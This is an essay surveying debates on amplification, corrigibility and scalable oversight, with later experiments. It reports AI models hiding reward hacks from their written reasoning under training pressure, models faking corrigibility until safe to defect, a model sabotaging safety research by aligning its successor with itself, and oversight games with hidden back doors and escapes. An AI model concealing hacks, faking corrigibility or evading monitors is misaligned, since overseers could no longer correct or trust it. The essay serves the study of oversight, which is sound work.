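Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times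 as common.

In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the model's thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the penalized run.

The accident is a clear case of the X-and-only-X problem. Reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is easy to reward, but the developers wanted a model that doesn't cheat.

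Developers could try to keep a model's reasoning useful as a warning by never penalizing it directly, but that would not be enough for informed oversight, because Christiano's overseer was supposed to use what it learned to decide which actions to reward. If the overseer catches a hack by reading the reasoning and penalizes only the action, the model still earns more reward by keeping its next hack out of the reasoning. Christiano also hoped to look inside the network, and its internals may be harder to fake than its written reasoning. But the same pressure to hide hacks would apply to any source of insight that affects the reward.

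Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet.

In 2018 Christiano attributed misalignment to specific optimization pressures, but neither he nor Yudkowsky could measure them. Researchers have begun to try. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures make a given trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training setups.

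## July to September 2018: whether alignment carries over from one generation to the next

Most of the earlier objections concerned a single round of amplification and distillation. In the summer of 2018, the critics asked whether one successful round gives any reason to expect another, and what each model is supposed to pass on to the next.

### Two guarantees

Christiano wanted every model in the series to satisfy two guarantees. The performance guarantee requires the model to do well on average over the tasks it faces. The control guarantee requires it never to work against its user on purpose, even on the worst possible input. Saunders had made much the same distinction in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, requiring the model to be competent only on average.

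A commenter combined the two into one score. Suppose that a model in situation o takes action a, that f measures how useful the action is, and that c measures how catastrophic the model's behavior in that situation is. The score is then

E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o))

where π is the model's whole way of behaving. The first term is an average over situations. The second looks only at the single worst situation, however rare. A model that does excellent work a million times and tries to seize control once has a fine first term and a terrible second one.

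The commenter doubted that this was enough for a useful AI, because the value of a decision often depends on other decisions. For example, one wrong character can crash a program, but a second one does no further damage. Christiano thought the overseer could allow for this by penalizing the first mistake more heavily. He considered some of the commenter's other cases, such as making an AI predictable, to be separate problems, like making an AI good at chess.

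The argument then proceeds by induction. In the base case, A[0] satisfies both guarantees. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a hypothetical A[0] that answers questions after training on Wikipedia. Its designers restrict it, perhaps by limiting how long it can reflect, so that it can't do anything dangerous that a person would fail to recognize. For the inductive step, if A[n] satisfies both guarantees, then so does H working with many copies of A[n], and this group can train an A[n+1] that satisfies them too.

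Zhu's FAQ describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. Amplification produces a group much more capable than A[n], and distillation produces a model with capability between the two, so the group should always be able to detect deception by the model it trains. Thorough inspection takes a lot of resources, so the group audits the new model at random and severely punishes any subversion it finds. If it audits one action in a hundred and never misses anything, and the model gains one point from each unaudited act of subversion, a penalty of more than 99 points gives subversion a negative expected score.

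Such a penalty deters a model whose goal is a high score. It is much less effective against a model that has a different goal and is waiting until nobody can punish it. The group's advantage isn't guaranteed either. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that although the overseer may be at least as strong as the system the model imitates, the model can turn out stronger than that system.

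Zhu also accepts in the FAQ that good intentions can get distorted. If well-meaning assistants delegate to one another in a long chain, the hundredth may have a badly garbled idea of what the user cares about. Christiano therefore wanted each model to pass on corrigibility, which Zhu describes as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A model that is unsure what people would approve of asks the assistants overseeing it, and they ask the person if they are unsure too.

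### Squiggles

Zhu posted the FAQ on July 1, 2018. Yudkowsky replied in the comments with his guess at where he and Christiano disagreed, starting with what training actually produces.

Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. Yudkowsky expected the trained network to behave as intended on most inputs and to have "weird squiggles" elsewhere. Image classifiers already had them. A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label it as something else entirely. Yudkowsky thought Christiano kept reasoning as if training for X produces X, when it produces something that mostly matches X.

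He thought this would be especially dangerous in a capable system. A plan that achieves something difficult is unusual compared with a random plan, so a system that searches for such plans keeps putting itself in unusual situations, where the squiggles are. A squiggle could also grow into an inner optimizer.

The loop adds a further problem, because an AI produced by gradient descent, squiggles included, helps to train its successor and, unlike gradient descent, may well have a stake in the outcome. Yudkowsky also doubted the base case. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years, so the first AI able to build better aligned AIs would already have to be very smart and dangerous.

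Christiano had answered the point about the base case in a 2017 Facebook exchange. He said the first model would be less capable than a person and similar to existing AI, and that intelligence would then rise gradually. Anyone trying to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200 could get help from an aligned AI with an IQ of 199. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that existing systems were too simple to help with amplification, and that adding the memory and planning they needed would introduce inner optimizers. MAKER has since shown that a fairly weak language model can take part in at least one kind of amplification, although the model had no opportunity to do harm in the puzzle used.

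Christiano replied to the concern about squiggles that developers would train the model on the inputs the system generates, and would keep training if those inputs changed. This lets developers correct ordinary mistakes after they happen, but not a mistake that disables the means of correction.

He therefore defined a catastrophic failure as one that people could never recover from, even if it happened in the lab. A model can avoid such failures without matching a person's judgment exactly, because it can leave a very wide margin around anything that might be irreversible. For example, a model that designs transit systems can make many mistakes about bus routes and still stay far from anything resembling an attempt to disable its monitoring.

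This hope requires that keeping the margin not make the task much harder, and that training be able to distinguish a model that always keeps it from one that would fail catastrophically in some rare case. Christiano felt that Yudkowsky hadn't engaged with this hope.

The margin helps a lot if the model can tell only roughly where the danger begins. But a squiggle may not be near any boundary. The altered photograph looks like an ordinary example of its kind, and the classifier still gets it wrong. A model could likewise keep a wide margin in every situation its trainers thought of and none in some other situation. So the argument depends mostly on the second condition. Christiano expected image classifiers to become robust to small alterations given enough data, capacity and training on altered images, and he asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

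They also disagreed about how long this would take to get right. Yudkowsky understood the plan to allow about six extra months to make a strange recursive process stable. He wrote that if that were realistic, adversarial networks would have worked on practically the first try. Christiano replied that, according to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they did work on the night he thought of them.

Christiano was happy to do plenty of tinkering as long as most of it could happen alongside progress in AI. He compared alignment to encryption software, which takes a lot of work to get right at first, but after that people can respond to faster computers by running the same program with longer keys. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment was like this, and took Yudkowsky to think there was more than a 90% chance that it wasn't.

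### A mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky's next objection concerned corrigibility. He agreed that it probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he thought that core would be very hard to find through training, because deference is unnatural for a mind.

To explain this, he imagined a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, though it is 3 times 17. He thought such a mind could exist and even be stable. It would act on the belief even when this harmed it, and never learn to work around the belief or fix it, while remaining excellent at everything unrelated to 51. But nobody would get such a mind by training on examples of what people think would follow if 51 were prime, since nearly everything else it learned would conflict with the belief.

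He argued that deference to people would have the same problem, because almost any detailed way of thinking well leads away from it. He compared it to a person's deference, learned in childhood, to aliens that eat babies. That deference might hold at an IQ of 100, but it would be much less likely to survive if the person became vastly smarter, understood the aliens exactly and began to rewrite their own mind.

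Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mostly asking whether a model trained to be corrigible in one situation would stay corrigible in a new one. His plan relied instead on an overseer training the model on every kind of situation that came up, and on methods for finding the exceptions. He cared more about how much bigger a model would need to be to behave corrigibly on all inputs and still do its job well, and about whether people could combine agents without introducing new incorrigible optimization.

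The comparison with 51 is weaker when the overseer trains each generation afresh. Training pushes against a false belief about arithmetic because the belief makes a model worse at many tasks, but it need not push against deference if the overseer rewards deference. Training does push against deference when deferring has a drawback, for instance when a model could finish sooner by not asking.

Zhu wasn't satisfied, because he suspected that many models would only seem corrigible until they could safely turn on people. Such a model might spend 99% of its thinking on doing exactly what a corrigible model would do, and 1% on working out whether it was still in training. Christiano replied that testers could give themselves advantages that the model's real surroundings would lack, such as setting its internal activity directly or searching for any input on which it had a remotely suspicious thought.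 He thought such an input should be easier to find than one on which the model did harm.

### Checking each step

Under Christiano's plan, people, and later models, check small pieces of reasoning for properties that together make the whole system intelligent and corrigible. Yudkowsky considered this the same problem as building an aligned AI, because anyone who knew which properties had that effect could use that knowledge to build the whole system without the recursion.

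He drew a comparison with flight. Engineers got airplanes by understanding aerodynamics, not by building birds and combining them into ever larger flocks that could carry more weight. Without that understanding, the flocks would not have helped.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the important steps would be visible. A person who can talk about Go but can't learn from playing it is missing part of general intelligence, and that kind of learning isn't verbal. An inspector would have to judge whether a step like "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go" was safe, and he saw no reason to think human judgment would be much use for that.

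Christiano agreed that any safe way of amplifying an agent could probably be used to build a safe but very expensive AI that doesn't use amplification, and called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. He guessed that this issue accounted for half of their disagreement, and that the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could provide a guarantee for the worst case.

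AlphaGo Zero supports him on the purpose of the recursion. Its designers already knew that searching every possible continuation would produce perfect Go, given unlimited computing power. The recursion let them approximate that search with a practical amount of computing power. So recursion can be useful to people who already have a slow method, but it doesn't supply one, and Christiano still had no slow method that he knew to be safe.

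### The one model that matters

Dai read the two guarantees literally and found a gap in the inductive step. The group that trains A[n+1] has to notice any harmful purpose that training introduces. The control guarantee ensures that the group won't do harm itself, but not that it will notice harm in somebody else. The performance guarantee ensures good work only on average, so the group might miss something obscure.

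Dai proposed a third guarantee, that the group can detect any violation of the control guarantee in a class of models that includes all its successors. The group must also be able to detect when a successor has lost this ability, because that successor could miss a violation in the next generation.

Christiano thought the performance guarantee already covered it. One of the group's tasks is, roughly, to find an input on which the new model would behave malignly, and a group that performs well on average will usually find one if it exists.

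Dai answered with a counterexample in which the group succeeds for every model it might have to test except the one it is about to train. With 10,000 possible models, the group would have a success rate of 99.99% but would still let the harmful one through.

In response, Christiano explained what he was averaging over. The group would repeatedly get the same assignment, to verify that the current model is benign, rather than face a random selection of models. This assignment would make up about half of its work, so a group that always failed at it could score no better than about 50% overall, which is clearly not good performance.

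He also hoped the repetition would turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one. If a group does badly on 10% of its tests, those tests are wasted, but the model doesn't necessarily do harm on 10% of inputs. If each test independently has a 10% chance of missing a harmful input, three tests will all miss it one time in a thousand, and six tests one time in a million.

But the tests aren't independent, because the same group runs all of them. If the group would never think to look in the right place, six tests are no better than one. For example, a model could behave well except when it sees the solution to a puzzle that the group can't solve. The group could catch this only by looking inside the model or by testing it in some way other than running it on ordinary inputs.

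Christiano also explicitly limited his argument to tasks that are "not too hard", meaning tasks that some model of the kind being trained could do well. He saw the purpose of research on worst-case failures as setting up the testing so that it would be such a task. He thought that searching for bad inputs and training on them would probably work with an overseer of unlimited ability. He also said that "we are just screwed anyway" if a group at this level had no way to certify that a model was benign.

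So the reply still depends on Dai's third guarantee, but in the form of an assumption about how difficult the testing is, and that assumption has to hold again in every generation.

### How many mistakes remain

The two then went into the learning theory behind the word "average". Christiano had in mind results about online learning, in which a system learns from a long series of cases that nobody has to draw from a fixed distribution. Its regret is how much worse it has done in total than the best model in some comparison class. A typical result limits total regret over T rounds to

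2√(d · log N · T)

where N is the number of models in the comparison class and d measures how many options the learner must try before it gets a useful signal.

Dai had read a version of the formula in which a single quantity served as both N and d. That quantity would be huge for a neural network, making the limit on regret useless. Christiano explained that only N has to be huge, and that it appears inside a logarithm. Suppose that N is a million and the learner has a million rounds. If d is 10, total regret is at most about 23,500, or 2.4% of the rounds. If d is also a million, the limit is over 7 million, which is more than the number of rounds, so it rules nothing out. Christiano hoped that demonstrations from the amplified group would keep d small, because a learner that sees a good option in each round doesn't have to find one by trial and error.

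Dai then pointed out that if a system's regret so far is 1,000 below the limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the guarantee. Christiano said the group could test 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny fraction of training. But the remaining mistakes might come after people start using the system, when AI may be moving far too fast for people to supply corrections. Christiano agreed, and added that this is true of any machine learning system.

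A guarantee of this kind provides little assurance against a mistake that can't be corrected afterward. It may also hold for most, but not all, of the models that appear during training. Dai noted that if there are more than 100 of them, a 99% success rate means that one could still be malign. Christiano proposed freezing any model that seemed fine and testing it for much longer before relying on it.

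### Armstrong's four outcomes

Armstrong had discussed the plan with Christiano and came away thinking they disagreed about whether "preserving alignment" was a useful idea. A[n] might be nice only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain policies. In that case, we can't infer that A[n+1] will be nice, since it may have the power and think of the policies.

Christiano confirmed that he meant something stronger, that an aligned agent won't take unaligned actions and will also assess a more powerful agent's decisions in a way that preserves alignment. This includes preserving the more powerful agent's own tendency to preserve alignment, and so on. Armstrong agreed that this works as a basis for induction but found it far less intuitive, since people would have to make sure that A[0] was aligned, that it would correctly judge its successors, and that they would correctly judge theirs.

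For any definition of alignment that fits both H and A[0], Armstrong expected one of four outcomes, the first three being more likely:

- It doesn't carry over from one model to the next.
- It carries over, but only because it already contains a complete account of what people value, so the induction achieves nothing.
- It carries over but is too narrow to make the final system safe.
- It carries over and the final system is safe, but one or two steps would have been enough.

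In the last case, people might have a description of human values that would be safe to use once they had solved a few specific problems. They could build a few levels of more capable AI, under tight restrictions, just to solve those problems.

One commenter illustrated the third outcome with an AI that is aligned in every way except that each version uses ten times as much energy as the one before. This flaw is present from the start but becomes dangerous only at scale. If the first version uses one watt, nobody will notice anything wrong for several rounds. After ten rounds the AI uses 10 gigawatts, which is a problem, and after 19 it uses 10 billion gigawatts, more than fifty times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

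Another commenter argued that Armstrong's list was plausible for agents that maximize some simple measure of value, but that amplification need not start with such agents. An agent could want to help people, know that it doesn't know how, ask them and defer to their answers. Its successors might do the same for many generations before they understood human values well enough to act on them directly. In that case the induction would be useful, because it would preserve the habit of deferring while the agents' understanding was still poor.

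This is the best answer to Armstrong in the exchange and essentially Christiano's own view. The habit would be simpler than human values, so the second outcome wouldn't apply, and it would still be enough to keep people in control. But the habit has to survive large increases in ability, and Yudkowsky denied that it would. The commenter claimed only that it was plausible.

### Many small steps

Another comment under Armstrong's post raised the problem of risk accumulating over many generations. If each generation independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the probability that alignment survives n generations is 0.999ⁿ. That is about 90% after 100 generations and 37% after 1,000. For alignment to have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 generations, each generation would need a 99.999% chance of preserving it.

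The commenter saw a dilemma in choosing how large each step should be. An overseer can more easily judge a successor that is only slightly more capable, which favors many small steps, but each extra step is another opportunity for failure.

Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls quickly enough as the steps shrink. Suppose developers split each of 100 steps into ten smaller ones. The table shows the chance that alignment is lost at some step.

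| Risk per step | Number of steps | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% (splitting doesn't reduce it) | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% (a tenth as much) | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% (a hundredth as much) | 1,000 | 1.0% |

Smaller steps are an improvement only if a step a tenth of the size carries less than a tenth of the risk. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on whether it does.

The arithmetic also holds only if a lost property never comes back, whereas Christiano expected corrigible systems to repair themselves. If a model goes wrong in 0.1% of generations, and each later generation has a 10% chance of repairing the fault, only about 1% of models will be faulty in the long run. Repair makes a big difference for honest errors. But a model that hides its fault and trains its successor to do the same won't be repaired, so the 37% is a better guide to deliberate deception.

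### The argument in 2025

In late 2025, a commenter on an Anthropic researcher's essay about why alignment might still be hard made the inductive argument again, saying that an aligned AI, N, can help people align AI N+1. The commenter reasoned that N+1 is less capable than N for most of its training, so N can help give it good values early and maintain them as it improves. The commenter used Claude Opus 3 as the base case and, for the inductive step, cited an experiment in which non-experts supervised a stronger model with an AI's help.

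That evidence is weaker than the commenter suggested. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing stronger AI, describes a 2022 result of this kind in its related-work section, in which teams of people and AI answered questions better than either did alone. It adds that other researchers have found that the benefits of such teams depend heavily on the task. Answering questions well together is also very different from catching a model that is trying to mislead the team.

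The Anthropic researcher called the commenter's proposal "the main hope" and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. The researcher's main fear was a model that sabotages safety research. If people used such a model to design its successor, it could align the successor with itself and leave taking over the world to a later generation, so it wouldn't need that ability itself. The same induction would then carry misalignment forward. The researcher also said that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review to catch problems and was not close to leaving the job to models.

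They disagreed about whether the task would get harder. The researcher argued that AI ability was growing exponentially, so each model would be further ahead of its overseer than the last one was. Another participant replied that the answer depends entirely on the units used to measure ability. The length of the tasks AI could complete had been growing exponentially, but ratings based on how often one model beats another had been rising in a straight line.

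This participant offered an argument for a constant gap. Suppose a model completes tasks of a certain length half the time, and its successor does the same for tasks twice as long. If one of the longer tasks is split in two, the older model completes both halves a quarter of the time. The successor therefore succeeds 50% of the time and the older model 25%, whatever the starting length. The researcher doubted that tasks can always be split like this, especially the task of overseeing a smarter system. Yudkowsky and Dai had raised much the same doubt in 2018.

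### Measuring a chain of overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the chain. They had language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or contain another, the Houdini. They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins ten games out of eleven, and compared those ratings with the model's general ability.

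The four games gave quite different results:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. Better models were better at both roles, but detection improved faster than deception.
- In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges. Better judges did better, and better debaters were no harder to judge.
- In a coding game, the Houdini hides a back door in a program. Better models succeeded more often, but only because more of their back doors worked. The working ones were no harder to detect.
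- In a role-played escape from an AI company, better Guards did better and better Houdinis didn't.

In a chain of steps, each Guard oversees a slightly stronger Houdini, which becomes the Guard in the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated the highest chance of success in each game when the final model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the back doors and 9.4% for the escape. The figure for debate is barely above chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The chances were lower still for stronger final models.

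Their formula also helps with the dilemma about small steps. The table shows its results for a total gap of 400 points, assuming that skill in both roles rises as fast as general ability. The Guard's head start is its advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability.

| Guard's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
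| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If overseeing a model is no easier than fooling the overseer, even a tiny step has close to an even chance of failing, so using more, smaller steps makes things worse. A few steps help when overseeing is easier, but too many still do harm.

Christiano's plan was meant to provide the head start by making the overseer a person working with many copies of the weaker model. Engels and colleagues mostly tested a weaker model without that kind of help, so their low figures are a poor estimate of how well amplification would work. The figures are better evidence that a series of slightly smarter overseers isn't enough by itself.

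They also extended the calculation to a whole chain that people have to run repeatedly, where any failure means losing control permanently. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of losing control reaches 50% after 69 runs. At 0.1%, it takes 693 runs.

All these figures come from simulations of single steps, with models that researchers had told to be deceptive. Engels and colleagues multiplied the results as if the steps were independent, but acknowledged that real steps might worsen or reduce one another's errors. In Christiano's loop, one step could worsen the next step's errors, because a harmful model that escapes detection in one round helps run the tests in the next.

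## Experiments in splitting up hard problems, 2018 to 2026

Amplification can give an overseer an advantage only if a group that divides up its work can outthink any one of its members. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide hard thinking, but they agreed that experiments could help settle the question, and Christiano expected results soon.

### A forecast of one to two years

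In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano saw a good chance that people could learn, with moderate training, to break a task like Yudkowsky's Hessian-free challenge into tiny pieces without anyone having to act as a human transistor. If he was right, he expected "good demonstrations" within one to two years.

He didn't expect anyone to carry out a hard task entirely this way. Models might eventually do most of the work, but he thought they would not manage anything as complicated as Hessian-free optimization until very late. In the meantime, a group could leave parts of its reasoning unexpanded and use an ordinary person's answer for each. Skeptics could challenge any of these answers, and the group would have to break down the reasoning behind it. If the group always succeeded, even on the parts that looked hardest, skeptics would have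 some reason to believe that the rest could be broken down too.

Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano said they had not. He was happy with the progress but said it was much slower than he had hoped. The delay had mostly changed his views about people, institutions and getting things done, though he accepted that others might draw different lessons.

By then he was working on physics questions, which he considered easier than designing Hessian-free optimization. He thought they still raised basically the same problems, so success on them would satisfy the spirit of his forecast. He invited the reader to check again in a year and count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

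The missed forecast shows that the experiments were hard to run. It is weaker evidence about whether people can split up hard thinking, because a small field with poor tools would have made slow progress either way.

### Toy problems with a program in charge

The first published test of the full loop came in October 2018. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network on five small problems with known solutions, such as finding the shortest path through a graph of 64 points.

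In the simplest problem, the network receives a fixed shuffle of 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions. To find its position after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. Each of these questions splits in the same way until only single shuffles remain, which the network can look up.

A short program, standing in for the human, chose the subquestions and combined the answers. It never gave the network the solution to a whole problem. In the shortest-path task, the program also had to improve on bad guesses. It queried the network for the first step of a route, got an alternative by querying again or picking a neighboring point at random, and kept whichever looked better. The network learned from the improved answers, so its next guesses were better.

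The loop learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples, but the loop consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second network learned to imitate how the program split questions. The loop used about twice as much computation per question. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a right answer at one level required several right answers at the level below. Christiano had described this multiplication of errors in 2016, but here it was mild enough for the loop to work.

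The experiment showed that the loop can be stable and can learn something that nobody demonstrated directly. But a program did the splitting, so the experiment was not evidence that people can split real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. OpenAI assumed that a person can identify clear smaller parts of a task and do the smallest ones. In its example, a person defending a computer network would ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The last question isn't obviously smaller than the original, since answering it requires knowledge of both kinds of attack.

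### Ought's trials with people

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, used human participants to test splitting up hard problems. It wanted to know when a group can do complex intellectual work if each member has very little context, a question it called factored cognition.

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments. Ought had switched from asking groups to produce answers in pieces to asking them to evaluate experts' answers in pieces. The judges could read only 650 characters at a time, or roughly 100 words. This is several times what Saunders's low-bandwidth overseers would see, but far less than a person could read in a day. Ought also tried using language models to split up the problems, and they reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions about facts on the web.

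*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reported a trial with claims about movie reviews. Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though no argument had more than five steps. Ought called the method brittle in its current form and hoped that larger trees, more varied evidence and better instructions would help.

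These results are discouraging for a plan that needs millions of steps, but the trial was small and used untrained judgment on vague material. Dai later called Ought's reported experiments not very conclusive and asked whether there had been any more since.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a separate trial that passed work along a line of people instead of down a tree. Each participant worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then left notes for the next person. In the 2018 exchange, a commenter had doubted that even ten million scientists with the same ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week.

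One participant recalled that a problem about prime numbers clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. The trial also led this participant to document later projects so that they would be easier to pick up again. Both observations suggest that splitting works well where a problem has a natural boundary and what is needed on the other side can be described briefly. Christiano's plan requires people to find such boundaries in nearly every problem.

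Another participant in these discussions pointed out that failure in such trials would not have refuted factored cognition. Nobody expected a small number of people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook without extra tricks, such as automating the splitting or reusing earlier answers. Ought had chosen experiments whose success would support a case for safety, and had not looked for ones whose failure would show that the idea was wrong. The trials could therefore do little to settle the argument with Yudkowsky.

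### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The physics questions gave a more definite result, but not the one Christiano had hoped for. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate, a method closely related to amplification. Two people who knew physics defended different answers to a problem before a judge who didn't know the subject. Each debater broke an argument into smaller claims, and the debate continued on one disputed claim until the judge could decide.

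The judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano also changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting vague language. A debater could cross-examine an opponent about what an earlier statement meant, and a teammate of the opponent who had seen the debate only up to that statement had to answer. This made it hard to choose whichever meaning had since become convenient. If the debaters were AIs, a copy saved at the time of the statement would answer instead.

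But dishonest debaters could still build an argument that contained a fatal error without anybody, including themselves, knowing where it was. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks another claim, A, that neither side can settle, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these statements is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split both statements again in the same way, using new claims that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

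The honest debater knows that F is false but can only say there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step looks fine, while the debaters disagree about whether it is probably sound.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes, which nobody has published. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which is false could also find the factors.

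In this case, a judge might notice that the dishonest argument relies on a notoriously hard problem. Judges had no such clue in the physics arguments. In one honest argument, less than half of the tree already had around 30 steps. The largest disagreement at the bottom was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of judges.

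The finding undermined a hope based on debate theory, which had shown that a judge with limited time could in principle supervise answers whose full justification was far too long to read. That result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. An argument is safe if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

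The same problem affects amplification. According to a reply under the post, the equivalent is splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree that splits a question badly and gets a wrong answer can look just like one that splits it well and gets the right answer, unless somebody unpacks the whole tree. This can happen without an attacker, since a group could choose a bad split by accident.

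Obfuscated arguments also count partly against Christiano's hope that checking would stay easier than searching. Any one step of such an argument is easy to check, but finding the step that needs checking may be as hard as the original problem.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that doesn't require the honest side to locate the flaw. One debater splits up a claim, and the other estimates how likely each piece is to be true. Their proof works only for honest arguments that don't depend on very small differences in these estimates. One reader was impressed by the mathematics but doubted it should do much to change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions.

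### Summaries and scientific papers

Language models soon let researchers test splitting on tasks without exact answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People could train the model at each level by writing or comparing short summaries, without having read the book.

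The researchers asked people who had read recent books, which were not in GPT-3's training data, to rate the summaries. About 5% of the best model's summaries got six points out of seven, similar to the average summary written by a person, and about 15% got five. This showed that people can train a model on a task too long for them to supervise directly. But the summaries often read like lists of events. A model that summarizes chapter two without access to the ending may leave out a detail that explains the ending, and no step higher in the tree can restore it.

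The tree was also simple, since it followed the order of the pages. Ought tried a more flexible approach in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), in which people wrote programs that divided a question among many calls to a language model. They then checked a record of every call for steps that went wrong, and improved those steps by splitting them further or supplying more context.

This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging how well participants had followed a treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers on language processing. The visible steps helped people find mistakes, but those people could see the whole process and compare its output with known answers. Without those answers, they might not have known which steps to fix.

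### Recursive language models

Newer models can split up a task without being told how. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab stored a long text outside the model, in a programming environment. The model received the question and wrote code to search the text, cut it up, and run other copies of a model on the pieces. This method could handle texts up to about 100 times longer than the model could otherwise take in.

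The arrangement resembles meta-execution, in which agents use pointers to a text instead of reading it, but is meant to increase ability. The main model can read any piece, however dangerous.

On one test, the model had to find all the pairs of entries in a long list that met some condition. GPT-5 scored close to zero when it read the list directly and 58% with the recursive method. When it could search the list with code but couldn't call other copies of itself, it scored about 44%. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the text outside the model and working through it with code. Delegating pieces to other copies added about 14 points.

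### Two computer-checked proofs

The two largest demonstrations of divided intellectual work came in 2026 and involved formalizing mathematical proofs, which means rewriting them in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. The formal version is far longer than the original because mathematicians normally leave out steps that experts will find obvious.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a project to formalize the theorem, and the work was expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude formalized it in 11 days, working largely autonomously. Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

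In their first attempt at teamwork, the agents made some early progress but then lost track of the state of the project and had trouble working together, according to *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明* from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. Only about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate code, came from these attempts.

The agents then moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of all the theorems and how they depend on one another. An agent can see which theorems the team has proved and which are ready to work on. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof and adds a plain-language description, so that other agents can find and use the theorem.

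This is close to what Christiano meant when he argued that people can distribute anything they can formalize. An agent that relies on a theorem needs only its statement, not its proof, which may run to thousands of lines, so nobody has to follow the whole argument. The graph also lets separate branches of the work share results, because once the team proves a theorem, every branch can use it. A commenter in 2018 had doubted that a tree could do this well.

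In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced an even bigger formalization, of the classification of finite simple groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its published proof, by many mathematicians over several decades, runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which formalized the proof in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.
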